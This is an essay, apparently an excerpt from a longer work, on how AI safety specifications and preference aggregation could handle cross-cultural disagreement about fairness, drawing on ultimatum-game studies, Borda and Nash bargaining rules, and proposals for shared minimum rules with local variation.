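People in many countries may use the same AI system, and they will not all want the same limits on what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI with limits written as a mathematical statement, so someone has to resolve such disagreements explicitly.

### A specification for many people

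The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails, assuming that the world model is right. For an AI that designs DNA sequences, the specification could rule out sequences useful for making pathogens, and the world model would relate molecules to disease. The verifier would check each sequence before a laboratory made it.

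Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by "collective deliberation". Their definition leaves out how deliberation should turn conflicting views into one set of criteria. This gap hardly matters for a rule against designing pathogens, which almost nobody wants an AI to do, but it matters a good deal for a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in having to write the criteria down, since regulators and the public can then read them and object.

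Most chatbots have no such specification, but their developers still combine people's preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a scoring model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough scoring model, this method ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

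Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Fifty-five rank A first, B second and C last, while 45 rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 55 votes against B and 55 against C, an average of 55. B gets only 45 against A but all 100 against C, an average of 72.5. The Borda rule picks the answer with the highest average, so B wins although most people prefer A. Borda tends to choose answers that few people strongly dislike, which may suit a divided public. But if C is only a clumsier wording of B, adding it has changed the winner, because A would have beaten B in a straight vote. Halpern and colleagues point to this sensitivity to near-copies as a weakness, since language models produce many versions of the same answer. Many developers also reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which would make A win without users knowing that the rule had changed.

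*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 people on an online discussion platform and reduced them to 75. About half of the content overlapped with the company's own list, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it described good behaviour more than forbidden behaviour. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a model trained on the public's list did as well on standard tests and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. So public input can change the rules without making the model worse. But one group's list can't show whether people in another country would write the same list or accept this one.

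Existing models may already fit some countries better than others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, in which models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and parts of Europe and South America. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of people's stated preferences about chatbots, calls the single aligned model an "illusion of consensus" and finds that people disagree about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its limits should be.

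### The argument against a single rule

The results from the ultimatum game suggest a simple argument:

1. Societies differ in what they treat as fair.
2. People accept a rule only if it fits their local norms.
3. Therefore people everywhere will not accept any single rule.

Societies differ in what they offer and refuse, but these differences don't always reflect disagreement about fairness. Most Yasawan villagers said a proposer should give half, even though some of them had given less. People may also share one idea of fairness but disagree about who has a claim to the money. Still, Almås and colleagues found that views about luck differ between countries, so some of the disagreement is about fairness itself.

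The claim that people accept only what fits their norms depends on what "accept" means. Mapuche responders took offers they called unfair, and farming households followed a harvest custom that many would not have chosen. If accepting a rule only means putting up with it, people accept plenty of rules they would not choose. If it means thinking the rule right, the claim is nearly true by definition, but no country's laws meet that standard either. A rule for a shared technology probably needs something in between, since people who merely put up with it may abandon it once they have an alternative.

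The local norm is also often unclear. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects to treating a society's moral rules as a simple fact to look up. He gives the example of a woman in a rural African community who defies her mother's wish that she circumcise her daughter. She may be mistaken about what her society requires, or she may be arguing that she and her daughter belong to a different, wider society. A developer who relied on a survey to find the local norm would probably have sided with the woman's mother.

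Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because societies with different norms can still accept some of the same divisions, as they did in the second round of games. The argument also needs the premise that no rule is acceptable in every society, which a difference between averages can't establish. One rule can also produce different results in different places. For example, dividing in proportion to work gives equal shares only where people work equally.

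### Windfalls and rules for a technology

There is a bigger gap between the games and decisions about AI. The players divided money that neither had earned, and nobody else lost anything however they split it. An AI system's specification might determine whether it may advise a sick person against a doctor's orders, or how much risk a self-driving car may impose on pedestrians to save its passengers time. Such decisions often leave nothing to divide, and many of the people affected never use the system. Those people would also live with the decision for years and could argue about it first.

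People also expect different behaviour from an AI than from a person, and they treat foreigners differently from compatriots (see earlier sections), so a norm for sharing cash with a neighbour may not carry over to an AI run by a foreign company.

The games are still relevant where an AI divides something, such as computing time or places on a waiting list. They also serve as a general warning that people will give up money to block an arrangement they resent. But they are weak evidence about which limits on an AI's behaviour people would refuse.

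How people behave also does not settle what they should accept. If responders in some village accept 15 per cent without complaint, an AI should not necessarily give them 15 per cent, because they might have learned to expect little from richer neighbours who have always taken the larger share. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions on practical, political and philosophical grounds whether AI systems should aim at people's combined preferences at all. The evidence on behaviour can still help show which good rules are worth proposing, because a rule that people refuse to live under does them little good, however well a philosopher can defend it.

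### A zone that everyone can accept

One reply to the argument is that people need not agree on the best outcome if there is some outcome they can all accept. This reply suits a safety specification better than it suits a bargaining solution. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so the specification separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and does not rank everything on a scale. Two societies with different ideals could therefore agree to the same specification.

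*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which several groups must each approve an AI system before its release. An algorithm proposes a random mixture of options and learns only whether each group accepts or rejects it, much as researchers learn from responders in the ultimatum game. A mixture can be acceptable to every group even when no single option is. Suppose a safety team insists on the cautious version of a chatbot in at least half of all conversations, and a group of users insists on the more capable version in at least 40 per cent. Using the capable version in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations satisfies both. If the users insisted on 60 per cent, no mixture would work.

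The games partly support this reply, since only about 3 per cent of responders in the second round would have refused half. But even a few refusals become a problem when each person has a veto. If people refused independently at that rate, ten people chosen at random would all accept an equal split about 74 per cent of the time, and a hundred would all accept it only about 5 per cent of the time. A rule for millions of people therefore can't require everyone to accept it, and somebody has to decide how many refusals to allow.

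The zone also depends on what each side gets without an agreement. A country that rejects a shared rule for AI may still be able to build its own system. If two countries are dividing 100 and each could get 45 alone, both could accept any division that gives the first between 45 and 55. If each could get 55 alone, no division satisfies both, even if they agree on what is fair.

### One rule with local weights

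Under the economist Ken Binmore's theory, a single rule of fairness is compatible with a great deal of variation. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (Binmore, 2001), he suggests that evolution gave everyone the same method of judging fairness, but that culture determines how much a stranger's gain counts. The method is to imagine choosing the terms of an agreement without knowing which party one will be.

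The rule this leads to is a weighted form of the equal-gains solution. If Adam and Eve gain g_A and g_E from an agreement, and their society gives them the weights w_A and w_E, the fair agreement satisfies

g_A / w_A = g_E / w_E

Binmore calls the weights measures of worthiness. With equal weights, Adam and Eve gain the same amount. If Adam's weight is 3 and Eve's is 2, Adam gets 60 of 100 units of money and Eve gets 40. Social psychologists found the same proportional rule in experiments, though Binmore notes that their work leaves open what makes a person worthy, which could be status, effort, merit or need.

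This seems to be what an international rule for AI would need, since each society could keep its customs by setting its own weights. The difficulty is that free weights can fit anything. The weighted Nash solution shows this most simply. Let one person get a share x of a sum of money and the other get 1 − x, with nothing for either if they disagree. With weights w and 1 − w, the solution is the x that makes

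x^w (1 − x)^(1 − w)

as large as possible. Taking logarithms gives w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x). This is largest where its slope is zero, which means

w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so x = w.

A responder's weight equals the share offered, so it is 0.25 for an offer of 25 per cent among the Maragoli and 0.51 for an offer of 51 per cent among the Sursurunga. Any offer between 0 and 100 per cent would fit the rule, so no offer is evidence for it. Binmore's own rule has the same defect in this game, because a share of x fits weights in the ratio x to 1 − x.

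The rule makes predictions only when researchers fix the weights independently, for example by estimating them from one kind of division and using them to predict another. Take A and B from the earlier example, where each unit is worth twice as much to B, who can use at most 60 of the 100. Suppose we find A's weight w from how the same two people split cash. The weighted Nash solution gives A 100w units, as long as this is at least 40. The weighted equal-gains rule gives A x units, where x/w = 2(100 − x)/(1 − w), so x = 200w/(1 + w).

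| A's share of the cash (%) | Units for A, weighted Nash | Units for A, weighted equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 57 |
| 50 | 50 | 67 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 |

The two rules now disagree by 15 units or more, and an experiment could show that one or both are wrong. It would also show whether weights are stable enough to use. Early evidence suggests they may not be, because the drop in Tsimane offers between the two rounds of studies means that the Tsimane's weights would have changed by 10 points within a few years.

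Binmore predicts that the weights, which reflect people's sense of one another's worth, will adjust over time until the fair division coincides with the ordinary, unweighted Nash solution. This prediction gives the theory content but makes it less attractive as a guide for AI, because the weights eventually stop correcting for unequal power. Binmore himself writes that this process erodes the norm's moral content, and he accepts that people may come to regard the powerless as unworthy when food is scarce. An AI that adopted such weights would treat people as their society already treats them, including those whom that society treats badly.

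His examples also show that customs can differ for reasons other than weights. In one, Adam and Eve are strangers who divide a hunted animal, and Eve is much the better hunter. If the whole band confiscates the meat from people who squabble over it, they split it equally. If the band doesn't step in, and whoever made the kill keeps the meat when they fail to agree, Eve takes five sixths. Only the disagreement point differs between the two cases, but a researcher who looked only at the divisions might wrongly conclude that the two bands valued Adam differently.

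Seabright doubts the foundation of Binmore's theory. He accepts that people probably inherit a readiness to follow moral rules, much as they inherit a capacity for language, and learn the particular rules from their society. But he finds no argument in Binmore's work that evolution would have favoured a shared method of judging fairness. If members of a band watched each other closely enough to enforce agreements, they could simply have bargained, and a gene for fair-mindedness would have put its carrier at a disadvantage. If they watched less closely, selfish people could have cheated on many of the agreements that a sense of fairness recommended. To solve this, Seabright proposes that people also evolved a real tendency to return kindness and punish cheating, which Binmore plays down.

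Even if the theory is right, local weights can settle a division only within a group, such as among the Gusii or among the Tsimane. An AI that must divide something between a Gusii and a Tsimane needs one set of weights for both, and if each side may choose its own weight, each has a reason to choose a high one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest that the public should settle such weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. They expect the right weights to differ between decisions, such as whether to build a system at all, which data to use and what to train it for. This is sensible, but the council also has to give its own members weights, so people would still have to agree on a procedure for that.

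### Agreeing on how to decide

People often accept a result they dislike because they accept the process that produced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls disagreement over how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" but adds that voting lets many institutions reach decisions anyway. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats the task as choosing a principled way to combine views, since there is no single true preference to discover.

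This reply avoids the weakest part of the argument from variation. The losers of an election can accept it without thinking that the winner's policies fit their norms. The ultimatum game provides almost no evidence against this reply, because the experimenter fixes the procedure and the players can refuse only the result.

For the same reason, the game gives no direct evidence in favour of it. People may disagree about procedures as much as about outcomes. Suppose three countries with 60, 25 and 15 million people vote on a rule, and everyone in the largest wants X while everyone in the other two wants Y. X wins by 60 million to 40 million if each person has a vote, but Y wins by two to one if each country has one. Each side can call its own procedure the fair one. Drawing lots would favour neither side, but people in different countries disagree about whether the results of luck are fair,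 so a lottery may be easier to accept in China than in Norway. Nobody seems to have tested this with rules for AI.

Some researchers would have the AI carry out the procedure itself. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to list everyone a decision affects, list the possible actions, and simulate the agreement these people would reach. The model must assume that they are rational and want to maximise their mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. This could be useful where the people affected can't meet. But many real bargainers do not share the view of how people should bargain that is built into these instructions. Students in Paris and Tokyo, for example, often gave up money to keep earnings equal. The language models' simulations of the Hadza and the Machiguenga were also wrong about what those peoples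 would offer and refuse, so a simulated agreement is a poor substitute for a real one.

A procedure can also make people seem to have consented to a rule when they haven't. Casper and colleagues warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for representing many views draw attention away from who holds power over AI. If a company consults the public and then chooses which results to use, people have agreed to be consulted, but the company has still made the rule.

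### Local rules above a common minimum

The remaining reply is to give up on one complete rule. Everyone would share a short list of things no AI may do, and each society would decide the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a system with several specifications. In one of their examples, which has a similar structure, a self-driving car follows a detailed rulebook in the conditions its designers planned for and a smaller core of safety rules in all others. The core could be the same in every country even though traffic laws differ.

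This is probably the easiest arrangement to accept, because the common part can be limited to matters on which people hardly disagree, such as whether AI should help make pathogens. The more it covers beyond these, the harder it becomes for people everywhere to accept. A minimum that included a right to equal treatment, for instance, would conflict with customs in some places, and people there might reasonably ask who had chosen it.

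Local rules would also leave much disagreement in place. Most of the variation in ultimatum offers was between people in the same society, and a national rule would not resolve differences of that kind. Opinions about AI might divide more sharply along national lines than offers do, but researchers would need to measure that.

A more detailed division would fit people better. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several scoring models for groups with different preferences, or adjust one model to each user. They also report the worry that a personalised model may narrow what people read and confirm what they already believe. Personal settings work only for choices that mainly affect the user. One person's chatbot can be blunt and another's polite, but two drivers can't each set how much risk their cars impose on the same pedestrian.

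A similar difficulty is that AI models can cross borders. Casper and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people anywhere can copy and alter it. A country that lets developers publish weights is therefore, in practice, deciding for its neighbours too. So the common minimum has to cover any effect one society's choices can have on another, and those may be the matters people disagree about.
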